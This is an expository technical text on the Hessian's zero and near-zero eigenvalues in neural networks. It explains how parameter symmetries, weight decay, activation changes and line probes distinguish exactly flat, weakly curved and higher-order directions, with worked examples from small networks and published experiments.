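Softmax, the function that turns a classifier's final scores into probabilities, gives the same result if all the scores rise by the same amount. This symmetry's generator does not depend on the weights, so ∂φ′/∂θ is zero and the identity gives Hφ′ = 0 everywhere. Arjevani proves this for any network with two outputs, a fully connected final layer and cross-entropy loss. Wherever the Hessian exists, it has at least h + 1 zero eigenvalues, or h if the final layer has no biases.

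The table omits permutations because they don't provide a continuous path of equivalent networks. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections preserves the function, but it moves the weights directly to a separate point. Without a path, there is no φ′, so the identity doesn't apply. Similarly, in the two-weight network with s = 1, flipping both signs takes the minimum (1, 1) to (−1, −1), and we can't infer the curvature at either point from this symmetry.

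A discrete symmetry can still force eigenvalues to be equal. Arjevani gives the example of the sum of all products vᵢvⱼ with i < j, which does not change when the n coordinates are permuted. For n ≥ 2, its Hessian has two nonzero eigenvalues, −1 repeated n − 1 times and n − 1 occurring once.

### The counting test

To measure how much of the near-zero bulk comes from known symmetries, we compute every generator at the trained weights and find the dimension of the space they span. We then project this space out of the Hessian and count the near-zero eigenvalues that remain. With an iterative method such as Lanczos, we do this by removing the vector's component in that space before and after each Hessian product.

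The dimension of the span can be smaller than the number of generators. In general, as Arjevani notes, it equals the dimension of the symmetry group minus the dimension of the subgroup that leaves the current weights unchanged. At the origin of the two-weight network, the generator (a, −b) is the zero vector, so the symmetry guarantees no null direction there. When s = 0, both directions at the origin are still null, but the counting test does not account for either of them.

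The symmetries account for every null direction in a linear network with N inputs, N hidden units and C outputs if the network fits its targets exactly, the inputs vary in every direction, and W₁ is invertible. The N² independent choices of A give N² independent generators, because AW₁ = 0 only if A = 0. The network has N² + NC weights, which leaves NC other directions. These all have positive curvature, because the network computes a single C × N matrix W₂W₁, and changing W₂ alone can change each of the NC entries of that matrix independently.

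For N = 20 and C = 3, this gives 460 weights, 400 zero eigenvalues and 60 positive ones. For N = C = 1, it gives the two-weight network, with one zero eigenvalue and one positive one. Kühn and Rosenow also construct the null eigenvectors explicitly by taking A = vuᵀ, where v is a right singular vector of W₂ and u is a left singular vector of W₁. The resulting N² generators are perpendicular to one another, so they only need rescaling to unit length before the projection.

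With a narrower hidden layer of M units, where N > M > C, there are generically still NC positive eigenvalues, but Kühn and Rosenow count M² + (N − M)(M − C) zeros. The invertible matrices explain only M² of these. For N = 20, M = 10 and C = 3, the network has 230 weights and 170 zero eigenvalues, of which 100 come from the generators (AW₁, −W₂A). The other 70 are changes D to W₁ for which W₂D = 0. Adding any multiple of D to W₁ leaves W₂W₁ unchanged, so these directions are also exactly flat, rather than higher-order.

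Symmetries usually guarantee far fewer null directions in a nonlinear network. If ReLU units replace the linear hidden layer in the network with N = 20, only the 20 diagonal choices of A remain symmetries, and the other 380 directions are no longer guaranteed to be null. Kühn and Rosenow argue that such directions become weakly curved, which the next section examines. Their larger ReLU network for classifying small images has 410,880 weights. Its 256 hidden units give 256 rescalings and its softmax gives 128 shifts, so these symmetries guarantee 384 null directions, fewer than one per thousand weights.

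### Exact flatness that the list misses

The symmetries in the table hold for every input and almost any weights. A trained network can also have other loss-preserving changes that depend on its particular weights or on the data used to measure the loss. Zhao and colleagues note that the full group of loss-preserving changes is often hard to characterise, so in practice people work with parts of it.

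Inactive units are the simplest case. If the input to a ReLU unit is below zero on every example, its output is always zero. Small changes to its incoming weights keep it inactive, and its outgoing weights have no effect because they multiply zero. A unit with 64 incoming and 10 outgoing weights contributes 74 exactly flat directions, one of which comes from the rescaling.

More generally, the activations in a layer can be linearly dependent, meaning that some fixed linear combination of them is zero on every example. Adding a multiple of that combination's coefficients to the incoming weights of any unit in the next layer doesn't change the network's outputs on those examples. Bushnaq and colleagues count one exactly flat direction per unit in the next layer for each such dependence. Pixels that are black in every image create such dependences among the inputs to the first layer.

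Such a dependence may hold only on the data at hand, and it is rarely exact in trained networks. If the combination of activations has a typical size of 0.01 instead of zero, the corresponding directions are weakly curved, with curvatures around 10⁻⁴ times those for a combination of typical size 1.

Bushnaq and colleagues identify another source of null directions in ReLU units that are active on exactly the same examples, which they call *synchronised*. These units act as a linear layer on those examples and output zero on all others. One can therefore mix their incoming weights and undo the mixing in their outgoing weights, as long as the units stay active on the same examples. A block of k synchronised units has up to k² flat directions, of which rescaling explains k. Attention heads with identical attention patterns also add flat directions, as many as 2d² for each synchronised pair of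 heads of width d.

These counts cannot always be added, because some weight changes appear in both when the layer before a synchronised block has linearly dependent activations. Bushnaq and colleagues correct for this by replacing k with the number of independent inputs that the block's units receive over the dataset. In the counting test, computing the dimension of the span of all the directions together is safer than adding up formulas.

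Arjevani analyses a network small enough to trace every null direction. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLU units each, two outputs and no biases, which makes 12 weights. It is trained to separate two clusters of points centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). At the global minima that training reached in the experiments, 8 of the 12 eigenvalues are zero. Rescaling the four hidden units explains four of these zeros, and the softmax shift explains two.

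The other two null directions each change one weight in the second layer. One first-layer unit is active only when x₁ + x₂ is positive, and the other only when it is negative. Each second-layer unit has a positive weight from one of them and a negative weight from the other. When the first-layer unit with the negative weight is active, the second-layer unit receives a negative input and outputs zero, whatever the size of that weight. Both negative weights can therefore vary within a range without changing the network's output, so both directions are exactly flat.

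### A kernel that grows with the square of the width

Arjevani also proves that such leftover directions can far outnumber the ones that symmetries explain. The theorem applies to ReLU networks with three layers of weights, biases in every layer and a single output. Both hidden layers have width h, which is also the number of inputs. Every weight and every bias in the second layer must be positive. For almost all such weights, the kernel of G (the space of its null directions) has dimension at least h(h + 2), and the kernel of the Hessian has dimension at least h(h − 1). Neither bound depends on the loss function or the data distribution, and the weights need not be at a critical point.

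The first hidden layer consists of ReLU units, so it never outputs a negative number. With positive weights and biases, every unit in the second hidden layer then receives a positive input and is always active. Writing σ for the ReLU function, the network reduces to

f(x) = W₃(W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

The output now depends on W₂ only through the single row W₃W₂, and on b₂ only through the number W₃b₂ + b₃. Each of the h columns of W₂ can move in h − 1 directions perpendicular to W₃ without changing the output. The bias b₂ can also move in h − 1 such directions, and one more direction changes b₂ and b₃ together while keeping W₃b₂ + b₃ fixed. This gives h² exactly flat directions. Rescaling the 2h hidden units adds 2h more, for a total of h(h + 2).

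With h = 100, the network has 20,301 weights and G has at least 10,200 null directions, only 200 of which come from rescaling. Bushnaq and colleagues would call the whole second hidden layer one synchronised block. The freedom is not a symmetry of the network in the usual sense, because it ends as soon as a unit in that layer switches off for some input.

The bound for the Hessian is lower because these points are generally not critical. The theorem starts from the h² − 1 flat directions in W₂ and b₂ that are perpendicular to W₃. The gradient term in the identity can remove at most h − 1 of these from the kernel, which leaves at least h(h − 1). At a family of exact solutions to a regression task, where the residuals vanish and the Hessian equals G, Arjevani obtains the full h(h + 2) for h of at least 4. The kernel has the same dimension if some, but not all, of the second-layer units are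 inactive, so one cannot tell from its dimension alone whether a network contains dead units.

These results show that scarce data, one of the causes in the previous section, does not explain all large kernels. Arjevani finds that the large kernel persists when the examples far outnumber the weights, and even for the expected loss over the whole data distribution. The positivity condition limits the theorem, since training may lead to second-layer weights of both signs. The argument also depends on ReLU being exactly linear for positive inputs. GELU, a smooth activation function, is only approximately linear there, so the extra directions are no longer null.

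For ReLU networks, a computed Hessian can also contain zeros that the true one lacks. Automatic differentiation treats a ReLU's second derivative as zero and ignores the kink where the unit switches on. Arjevani gives the example of a unit that outputs σ(x − w), where x is standard normal. At w = 0, the average output has a second derivative of about 0.4 with respect to w, but averaging the automatically computed second derivatives gives 0. G contains only first derivatives of the outputs, so it does not have this problem.

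### Functional dimension and the directions left over

Researchers often call function-preserving changes to a ReLU network *hidden symmetries* when they go beyond permutations and rescalings. J. Elisenda Grigsby and co-authors have studied such exact degeneracies. In follow-up work, they measure them through the *functional dimension*, according to *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026). To compute it, one stacks the gradients of all outputs on a finite set of probe inputs into a matrix J and finds its rank. This rank is the number of independent ways small changes to the weights can change those outputs, to first order.

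For squared error, G on the probe inputs is JᵀJ up to a constant factor, so it has the same rank as J. The number of null directions of G is therefore the number of weights minus the functional dimension. This count includes null directions that a list of symmetries would miss, but on its own it does not show which of them are exactly flat. In the linear network with N = 20 and C = 3, the functional dimension is 60.

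Every null direction of G is exactly flat for the behavioural loss on the probe inputs if J has the same rank at all weights near the trained network and the outputs on those inputs vary smoothly there. Under these conditions, the constant rank theorem implies that the nearby weights giving the same outputs form a smooth surface, and every null direction of G is tangent to it. In the two-weight network, J has rank 1 everywhere except at the origin, where it has rank 0, so the theorem applies at every minimum with s > 0 but not at the crossing. In larger networks, checking that the rank is constant means comparing numerical ranks, which again requires choosing a threshold.

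Higher-order directions can appear at points where the rank of G is lower than at points nearby. Consider a network with two tanh units, one input and both outgoing weights fixed at 1, so that f(x) = tanh(w₁x) + tanh(w₂x). Suppose both trained weights equal the same positive number w. No continuous change to w₁ and w₂ preserves f, so the network's symmetries are all discrete and the counting test predicts no null directions. But raising w₁ by t and lowering w₂ by t leaves f unchanged to first order in t, so G has one null direction.

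To second order, this move changes the output by t²x² tanh″(wx), where tanh″ is the second derivative of tanh. The behavioural loss therefore rises as t⁴. Changing the sum w₁ + w₂ cannot cancel this effect, because it alters the output by a multiple of x tanh′(wx), a different function of x. The direction is higher-order, and the minimum is isolated, like that of x² + y⁴.

If the outgoing weights v₁ and v₂ can also vary, the same pair of units gains an exactly flat direction, because raising v₁ and lowering v₂ by the same amount leaves the network's output unchanged. This agrees with Bushnaq and colleagues, who state that linearly dependent activations always give exactly flat directions. They add that when the output's derivatives with respect to the inputs of a layer's units are linearly dependent instead, the resulting directions are null, but the loss may still rise along them at higher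 order.

A null direction that remains after the counting test can therefore be either exactly flat or higher-order. In the two-cluster network, both remaining directions are exactly flat, while in the network with two tanh units, the single remaining direction is quartic. If the eigenvalue is only numerically close to zero, the direction may also be weakly curved.

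## Breaking or removing a symmetry and watching the spectrum

Known symmetries explain only some of the near-zero eigenvalues of a nonlinear network, and the rest may be exactly zero or just small. Changing the network or its loss can tell us more about them. If a symmetry causes a zero eigenvalue, breaking that symmetry slightly should raise the eigenvalue by an amount we can calculate in advance. An eigenvalue with another cause should generally respond differently.

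### Weight decay on the two-weight network

Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, breaks the rescaling symmetry of the two-weight network. The loss becomes

L_μ(a, b) = (ab − s)² + μ(a² + b²), with 0 < μ < s.

Doubling a and halving b still preserves the product ab but usually changes the penalty, so the minima no longer form a curve. Only two remain, at a = b = √(s − μ) and a = b = −√(s − μ). The product at both is s − μ, slightly below the target, because the penalty pulls both weights towards zero.

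The eigenvalue along (1, −1), which was zero, is now exactly 4μ. With s = 1 and μ = 0.01, it is 0.04, and the other eigenvalue is 3.96. Half of the 4μ comes from the penalty, which adds 2μ to the curvature in every direction. The other half comes from the remaining error. As with early stopping, the unpenalised loss has curvature 2(s − ab) along (1, −1), which is 2μ here.

Someone who trains with weight decay but computes the Hessian of the unpenalised loss will therefore find a curvature of 2μ at this point. The unpenalised loss still has its rescaling symmetry, but its gradient here is −2μ(a, b) instead of zero, so the symmetry no longer guarantees a null direction. The Gauss–Newton matrix G still gives 0. Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026), in *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks*, analyse the same pair of weights with the loss halved, and stress that the raised direction still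 carries no Fisher information, so the penalty rather than the data determines the position along it.

The same calculation works for larger networks. At a minimum of L + μ|θ|², the gradient of L is −2μθ. Suppose a symmetry generator has the form φ′ = Sθ for a fixed matrix S. The identity that links symmetries to the Hessian then gives Hφ′ = 2μSᵀθ, where H is the Hessian of L alone. The result depends on the kind of symmetry:

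- For ReLU rescalings, S is symmetric, so the curvature is 2μ without the penalty term and 4μ with it.
- For rotations of a linear hidden layer, S is antisymmetric. The curvature is −2μ without the penalty term and 0 with it, because rotations do not change the sum of squares.
- The softmax shift does not depend on the weights, so its curvature is 0 without the penalty term and 2μ with it.

In the query and key matrices of an attention head of width 64 without rotary embeddings, weight decay raises the curvature along up to 2,080 null directions to 4μ and leaves it at zero along up to 2,016. These values assume an equal penalty on all weights and fully converged training.

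Varying μ can also help separate the three kinds of near-zero direction. Suppose the penalty on a weight y is μ(y − c)², which pulls y away from the unpenalised minimum at y = 0. If the loss does not depend on y, the curvature at the new minimum is 2μ. If the loss contains ηy², the curvature is 2η + 2μ, which stays above 2η however small μ becomes. If the loss contains y⁴, the minimum moves to about (μc/2)^(1/3), where the curvature is about 12(μc/2)^(2/3). With c = 1 and μ = 10⁻⁶, the curvature is about 0.00076 for the quartic loss and 0.000002 for the flat one. The comparison fails when c = 0, because the curvature in the quartic direction is then also 2μ.

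Weight decay can create a null direction. When μ reaches s, the two minima of the two-weight network merge at the origin and the loss becomes s² + s(a − b)² + a²b². The curvature there is zero along (1, 1), although no continuous symmetry causes this, and the loss rises as the fourth power of distance. Without a penalty, the network has no isolated quartic minimum like this one. For s = 0.001, a weight decay of 0.001 produces it. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, show that training slows down when μ = s, with the weights' distance from the minimum shrinking as 1/√t instead of exponentially.

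### Linear networks with weight decay

Ladewig and colleagues derive formulas for every Hessian eigenvalue of a linear network trained with weight decay. We can apply them to the earlier network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, which without a penalty has 400 zero eigenvalues and 60 positive ones. We assume the inputs are uncorrelated with variance one, and the target map has three distinct singular values, all larger than μ. The eigenvalues at the penalised minimum are as follows:

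| Direction | Number | Penalised Hessian | Unpenalised Hessian at the same point | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the product W₂W₁ | 60 | positive | positive for small μ | positive |
| Symmetric mixing of hidden units | 57 | 4μ | 2μ | 0 |
| Incoming weights of idle units | 289 | 2μ | 0 | 0 |
| Rotations of hidden units | 54 | 0 | −2μ | 0 |

The last three rows add up to the original 400, and G is zero in all of them. Only 54 directions are still exactly flat for the penalised loss. Ersoy and colleagues point out that these 54 are flat because the upward curvature of the penalty cancels an equal downward curvature in the unpenalised error. A researcher who left the penalty out of the Hessian would find 54 negative eigenvalues and might wrongly conclude that training had stopped at a saddle.

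The 289 directions show that comparing the two spectra mixes the effect of breaking the symmetry with the effect of moving to a different minimum. Without a penalty, the first weight matrix can be invertible, with rank 20. At the minimum with weight decay it has rank 3, however small μ is, because the penalty removes everything the network does not need. After a suitable rotation of the hidden layer, 17 hidden units have no incoming or outgoing weights. Moving to the new minimum can also take a long time, because differences in scale between the layers decay at a rate proportional to μ.

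In deeper networks, the minimum can disappear abruptly. With a third weight, the loss becomes (abc − 1)² + μ(a² + b² + c²). A minimum with nonzero weights exists only up to μ ≈ 0.47, where each weight is still about 0.63. The origin is also a local minimum for every positive μ, with curvature 2μ in all three directions. A small increase in weight decay can therefore make training converge to the origin, and lowering μ again need not bring the weights back. Comparing spectra before and after such a jump would give no information about the original null directions.

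### From linear units to ReLUs

We can keep the minimum fixed by generating the targets from a network with known weights, called the teacher. The trained network, called the student, fits these targets exactly if it has the teacher's weights. If we make the same change to the activation function in both networks, those weights remain an exact minimum.

Replacing the linear hidden unit in the two-weight network with one that has activation z + εz² breaks the symmetry and makes the output b(ax + ε(ax)²). Suppose the teacher has a = b = 1 and the inputs come from a standard normal distribution. Raising a by t and lowering b by t then changes the output by εtx² to first order, and the average squared change is 3ε²t². The eigenvalue that was zero is therefore about 3ε² for small ε. It scales as ε² because the output change is proportional to ε and the loss squares it.

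Kühn and Rosenow ran this experiment with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs. Their activation leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 1 − ε, so ε = 0 gives a linear network and ε = 1 gives a ReLU network. They drew the teacher's weights and the inputs from normal distributions and computed the Hessian at the teacher's weights for each ε.

The eigenvalues for the 20 rescalings stayed at zero because the rescalings are exact symmetries for every ε. The other 380 zero eigenvalues rose, and nearly all grew as ε² all the way to the ReLU network. Three left this trend near ε = 0.5 and joined the large eigenvalues. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the gradients of the three outputs no longer average to zero, and these averages add three directions of high curvature. The final spectrum had 63 large eigenvalues, 377 small positive ones and 20 zeros.

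The ε² growth also says something about the eigenvectors. The activation is a mixture of z and its absolute value |z|. Since each input x is as likely as −x, the cross terms between the two parts cancel, and

H(ε) = (1 − ε/2)² H_lin + (ε/2)² H_abs.

Here H_lin and H_abs are the Hessians of networks with the same weights but activations z and |z|, respectively. If an eigenvector in the bulk had a component outside the null space of H_lin, its eigenvalue would gain a negative correction proportional to ε⁴. Kühn and Rosenow saw almost no such correction, which implies that these eigenvectors stay close to the linear network's symmetry directions. Physicists call such directions, with their slightly raised eigenvalues, pseudo-Goldstone modes.

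The rank of the Hessian jumps as soon as ε is positive, while the eigenvalues change smoothly. The linear network (ε = 0) has 60 positive eigenvalues and a learning coefficient of 30. For any ε above zero, the network has 440 positive eigenvalues and the only null directions are the exactly flat rescalings, so the learning coefficient is 220. At ε = 0.001, however, the eigenvalues raised from zero are about a million times smaller than in the ReLU network, and in single precision they could easily be mistaken for zero.

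The ε² law is less reliable in deeper networks. The general argument only shows that the eigenvalues grow no faster than ε² near the linear network, which allows slower growth. In a version with two hidden layers of 20 units, most eigenvalues stopped following ε² before ε reached 1, and the smallest positive ones seemed to follow higher powers of ε. The high-curvature eigenvectors also overlapped more with the symmetry directions, with an overlap of about 0.2 instead of nearly 0.

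### Overlap in a trained image classifier

For networks trained on real data, which have no known teacher, Kühn and Rosenow copied the trained weights into a network without ReLUs and used the null space of that network's G as a reference. They measured the *overlap* of each eigenvector of the ReLU network with this reference space. The overlap is the squared length of the unit eigenvector's projection onto the space, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

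The 410,880-weight classifier mentioned earlier had 3,072 inputs and two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units each. It reached about 53% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The full Hessian would have needed more than a terabyte of memory, so Kühn and Rosenow computed only the 5,000 largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors.

Before training, they *whitened* the images. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so a few combinations of pixels vary a lot between images and most vary very little. Weights attached to a combination that hardly varies have little effect on the output, so their curvature is small whether or not a symmetry is involved. Whitening gave the 100 most variable combinations equal variance and left the others with much less. Only nine of the ten softmax outputs are independent, so the linear network should have 100 × 9 = 900 high-curvature directions.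 The other 409,980 directions form the reference space.

The leading 900 eigenvectors of the ReLU network had almost no overlap with that space, apart from nine outliers that again come from the average gradients. Beyond the 900th, the overlap rose to nearly 1.

The reference space contains 99.8% of all dimensions, so a random direction has an average overlap of 0.998, with a standard deviation of about 0.0001. An eigenvector unrelated to symmetry would therefore be expected to have an overlap near 1, so the high values mean little by themselves. The evidence comes from the leading eigenvectors, whose overlaps are hundreds to thousands of standard deviations below the random average.

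Kühn and Rosenow used the same measurements to infer where the eigenvectors they could not compute lie on average. The 5,000 leading eigenvectors together cover about 95% of the 900-dimensional space of high curvature, whereas 5,000 random directions would cover about 1.2%. The remaining 405,880 eigenvectors share the other 5%, which is equivalent to 45 dimensions. The average part of each that lies outside the reference space is therefore about 0.0001, roughly one twentieth of the value for a random direction. This places the remaining eigenvectors deeper inside the reference space than random directions on average, although individual eigenvectors could differ.

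Without whitening, the coverage fell to 88% and the overlap rose gradually, with no sharp step at the 900th eigenvector. Unwhitened inputs differ in variance, which spreads out the eigenvalues, and overlap alone cannot distinguish this effect from that of broken symmetries.

The reference space also has several sources. Mixing the hidden units of neighbouring layers accounts for 32,768 of its dimensions (about 8%), and the softmax shift accounts for 128. Another 26,748 come from input combinations with low variance. The largest part, 350,336 dimensions (about 85%), consists of changes to the first weight matrix that the later layers of the linear network cancel. Kühn and Rosenow count these among the architectural symmetries, but they exist because the linear network maps 128 hidden units to only nine independent outputs.

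High overlap is more informative when the symmetry space is small. Kühn and Rosenow also studied a linear convolutional network, which slides a kernel of 11 weights along its input and combines the results with 190 output weights. The network has 11 independent symmetry directions if the input wraps around at its ends, but only the rescaling symmetry remains if it doesn't. Even without wrapping, the eigenvectors of the 11 smallest eigenvalues had overlaps close to 1 with the original symmetry directions, compared with 0.055 for a random direction.

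### Weakly curved or exactly flat

In the teacher experiment, 377 of the 397 eigenvalues in the ReLU bulk belong to weakly curved directions. Counting the symmetries of the linear network would wrongly classify them as exactly flat. The image classifier probably has many such directions too, since its ReLU units break almost all the symmetries of its linear counterpart. But the overlap measures an eigenvector's direction, and the classifier experiment did not compute the curvature of the bulk, so some of the classifier's bulk eigenvalues could still be exactly zero.

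Training with weight decay makes the exact zeros harder to find. Kühn and Rosenow used a weight decay of 0.0001 and left it out of the Hessian they report. If training had converged completely, the 256 rescalings of the hidden units would have had eigenvalues of 0.0002 in that Hessian. These nonzero eigenvalues would hardly affect the overlaps of the leading eigenvectors, but they would make a count of zeros in the bulk inaccurate. Using G instead of the Hessian would avoid the problem.

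Arjevani's proofs of large exact kernels apply to networks in which every unit of the second hidden layer is always active, so they need not conflict with the picture of a weakly curved bulk. Changing the activation for negative inputs has no effect on such a layer, so its linear symmetries remain and the corresponding directions stay exactly flat. In the teacher network, by contrast, the weights have both signs and the inputs are symmetric about zero, so each hidden unit is inactive on half the inputs.

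Trained networks can fall anywhere between these extremes. If a group of units in one layer is active on all but one example in 10,000, only that example contributes to the curvature along the directions that mix them. The curvature averaged over the data is then about 1/10,000 of that example's contribution. In such a network, adding more data could turn an eigenvalue that seemed to be exactly zero into a small positive one.

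### Networks built without symmetries

One can also remove a symmetry entirely by designing the network without it. In the two-weight network, fixing b = 1 during training leaves the loss (a − s)², which has a single minimum with curvature 2. The null direction is gone because b is no longer trainable. Fixing b = 0.01 instead gives a curvature of only 0.0002, so a network can have a near-zero eigenvalue without any symmetry.

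Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) tried two designs in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*. The first fixes some of each unit's incoming weights at random values, with a different pattern of fixed weights for each unit. They found that the fixed weights had to be much larger than typical initial weights, for example with a standard deviation of 1 rather than about 0.03. The second multiplies each unit's input by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on a fixed random mixture of all the layer's inputs. Units are then no longer interchangeable, and rescaling one unit affects the others.

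These designs should change the Hessian only slightly. Lim and colleagues prove that fixing weights removes permutation symmetries, but permutations do not create null directions. They believe, but have not proved, that it also removes rescaling symmetries. For the gated design, they prove that the activation has neither permutation nor rescaling symmetries. Both designs should therefore have one fewer null direction per hidden unit than a ReLU network. In a network like the image classifier above, that would be 256 out of 410,880.

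Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024), in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, keep the architecture but replace weight decay with the penalty γ|θ + θ₀|², where θ₀ is a fixed random vector. Ordinary weight decay leaves the two-weight network with two equally good minima, related by flipping both signs, and the random shift makes one of them better. They prove that the shift removes all such reflection symmetries when the loss has countably many. To handle rotations, which involve uncountably many, they also give each weight a slightly different penalty strength.

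A symmetry can be gone in this sense and still leave an eigenvalue too small to detect. For example, a network with two hidden units, output (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x and ordinary weight decay μ has a circle of minima, traced by rotating the two units into each other. Suppose the penalty becomes μ(1 + δ) on the first unit's weights and μ(1 − δ) on the second's, with δ small and positive. The network then uses only the second unit at the new minimum, and the curvature along the former circle is 4μδ. With μ = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, this is 0.000004, which is below many of the thresholds used to classify eigenvalues as zero.

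Neither method was designed to test near-zero eigenvalues. Lim and colleagues examine whether one can average the weights of two trained networks, how well Bayesian training works, and how easily another network can predict a network's accuracy from its weights. They also follow the loss along a straight line between initial and trained weights. In these experiments, they don't count null directions before and after removing a symmetry. Ziyin and colleagues mainly ask whether networks escape from states in which they use only part of their capacity. The direct comparisons of spectra come from the teacher experiments and the formulas for linear networks.

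A before-and-after count in networks trained from scratch would also be hard to interpret. Ziyin and colleagues started a ReLU network with some identical hidden units and trained it on MNIST. The ordinary network stayed trapped, and its loss was higher when more units were identical. After they removed the symmetries, the starting point no longer affected the solution. Identical units add their own null directions, so the two trained networks would have different spectra even if removing the symmetry did not directly change any eigenvalue.

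Keeping the trained weights fixed and changing only the activation is safer. The behavioural loss makes this possible for any network, and one can compute G at each step between linear units and ReLUs. A penalty centred on the trained weights would also keep the minimum in place, but it would raise every eigenvalue by the same 2μ, so it could not be used to distinguish one null direction from another.

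## Measuring how fast the loss rises along a null direction

Another way to learn about a near-zero eigenvalue is to leave the network and its loss unchanged, move the weights along the eigenvector and measure how much the loss rises. In the simplest version, the *line probe*, one takes a unit eigenvector v and computes

Δ(t) = L(w* + tv) − L(w*)

at a series of distances t, using the same data each time. One then plots Δ against t with both axes logarithmic. If Δ = Ct^p, then log Δ = log C + p log t, and the points lie on a straight line with slope p. A weakly curved direction gives a slope of 2, and the y-direction of x² + y⁴ gives 4. At a minimum of a smooth loss the lowest power cannot be odd, because an odd power is negative on one side. A null direction therefore gives a slope of at least 4, or no rise at all.

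### The usable range of distances

At small t, rounding hides the rise in the loss. If the loss at the minimum is about 1, single precision cannot resolve an increase much below 10⁻⁷. For Δ = t⁴/4, the rise is therefore unmeasurable at distances below about 0.026 in single precision, or about 0.0002 in double precision. Smaller rises can be measured in the behavioural loss, because it is zero at the minimum and squares the rounding errors in the outputs. With outputs of size about 1, single precision can then resolve the rise at distances down to about 0.0005.

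At large t, higher powers of t dominate the rise in loss. If a direction has curvature h and a quartic term t⁴/4, the quadratic and quartic terms are equal at t = √(2h), where each is h². When h² is below the rounding floor, the direction looks quartic at every distance where the rise is measurable. With a loss of about 1 at the minimum, the line probe therefore misses curvatures below about 0.0003 in single precision and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ in double precision. Real networks can have curvatures this small. Huang and colleagues computed all 4,611 eigenvalues of small recurrent networks and found a smooth decay over nine orders of magnitude from a largest value of about 11, with no gap between sharp and flat directions.

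An inaccurate eigenvector also distorts the measurement at small distances. If v has a component of size e along a direction of curvature h, the measured loss rises by an extra ½he²t², which exceeds t⁴/4 whenever t is below e√(2h). For h = 100 and e = 0.001, this happens below t = 0.014. A slope is therefore convincing only if it stays the same over a wide range of t, say a factor of ten, between the small distances where these errors dominate and the large ones where higher powers of t dominate.

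The probe should cover both signs of t. Averaging Δ(t) and Δ(−t) cancels all odd powers, including the linear term from any gradient left after training. Without averaging, a gradient of 10⁻⁴ along v would outweigh t⁴/4 up to t = 0.07. Averaging does not cancel the false curvature that early stopping causes. If the two-weight network has s = 1 and training stops at a = b with ab = 0.99, the loss along (1, −1) rises by 0.01t² + t⁴/4. The slope is then about 2 well below t = 0.2 and about 4 well above it, although the direction is exactly flat for the network's function. The behavioural loss removes the quadratic term but keeps t⁴/4.

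Plotting the loss separately for positive and negative t also helps, especially with ReLU units. If a unit stays inactive until t reaches t₀ and then adds (t − t₀)² to the loss, the slope on the logarithmic plot beyond t₀ is 2t/(t − t₀). This slope is very large just beyond t₀ and falls through 4 at t = 2t₀. For negative t, the unit stays inactive and the loss does not rise.

### Two wrong answers from the two-weight network

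With s = 1, the minima form the curve ab = 1. A straight probe from a = b = 1 along the unit null vector v = (1, −1)/√2 follows the curve's tangent and so leaves the curve, and at distance t the loss is exactly t⁴/4. Wherever this rise exceeds the rounding error, the log-log plot is a straight line with slope 4 on both sides, even though the loss is exactly flat along the curve tangent to v. Higher precision only extends the line to smaller distances.

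Now take s = 0.001 and the weakly curved direction (1, 1)/√2. The loss along it is

Δ(t) = 2st² + √(2s)·t³ + t⁴/4.

The quadratic and quartic terms are equal at t = √(8s), or about 0.09. For positive t, the slope rises from 2.2 at t = 0.01 to 3.0 at t = 0.09 and 3.8 at t = 0.9, so a probe that starts beyond 0.09 suggests a higher-order direction.

For negative t, the loss rises to one millionth at t = −0.045, where the path crosses the origin, and falls back to zero at t = −0.09, where the probe reaches the other branch of minima. An isolated quartic minimum would have no such branch. Averaging the two sides removes the cubic term and lowers the slope at t = 0.01 to 2.02, but it also hides the second minimum. Shorter steps correct the result for the weakly curved direction but have no effect on the result for the exactly flat one.

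### Letting the other weights readjust

To correct for a curved valley, we let the path bend. Suppose v is the only null direction, and consider the path

w(t) = w* + tv + t²z,

where the vector z describes how the other weights readjust. We expand the loss in powers of t up to the fourth. Write c for the fourth derivative of the loss along v, and b for the vector obtained by taking the third derivative twice along v and leaving the remaining slot open. (This b is unrelated to the weight b.) The terms are as follows:

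- The Hessian contributes ½t⁴zᵀHz. Everything else in the quadratic term vanishes because Hv = 0.
- The third derivatives contribute ½t⁴bᵀz. The t³ term vanishes because w* is a minimum.
- The fourth derivative contributes t⁴c/24.

The loss therefore rises by t⁴(½zᵀHz + ½bᵀz + c/24), and we choose z to make this as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to z to zero gives Hz = −b/2. This has a solution because b is perpendicular to v at a minimum. The solution is z = −½H⁺b, where the pseudoinverse H⁺ inverts H on the curved directions and ignores the null one. Substituting it back leaves

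t⁴(c/24 − bᵀH⁺b/8).

The first term is the quartic rise along the straight line, and the second is the part that readjustment removes.

For (ab − 1)² at a = b = 1, the fourth derivative along v is c = 6. The vector b lies along (1, 1)/√2 with component −2√2, and the curvature in that direction is 4. The coefficient is therefore 6/24 − (8/4)/8 = 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, as expected for an exactly flat direction. For x² + y⁴, c = 24 and b = 0, so the coefficient is 1 and the direction is higher-order.

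A corrected quartic coefficient of zero does not prove that a direction is exactly flat. For example, the loss (x − y²)² + y⁶ has a coefficient of zero along y, but it rises as y⁶ along the valley floor x = y². Detecting this rise requires either repeating the calculation at sixth order or following the valley away from the minimum in many small steps, as Huang and colleagues do.

### Computing the coefficient

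A program can compute b and c without storing any large array of derivatives. Differentiating the loss twice along v gives the curvature vᵀHv, and the gradient of this curvature with respect to all the weights is b. Differentiating the loss four times along v gives c. Automatic differentiation can do both with about as much computation as a few ordinary gradients, but, as with the Hessian, it does not account for the kinks of ReLU units.

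The conjugate gradient method solves the remaining linear system, Hz = −b/2, using only Hessian-vector products. In the worst case, the number of products grows as the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest nonzero eigenvalues of H. If that ratio is a million, each further digit of accuracy can take about a thousand products.

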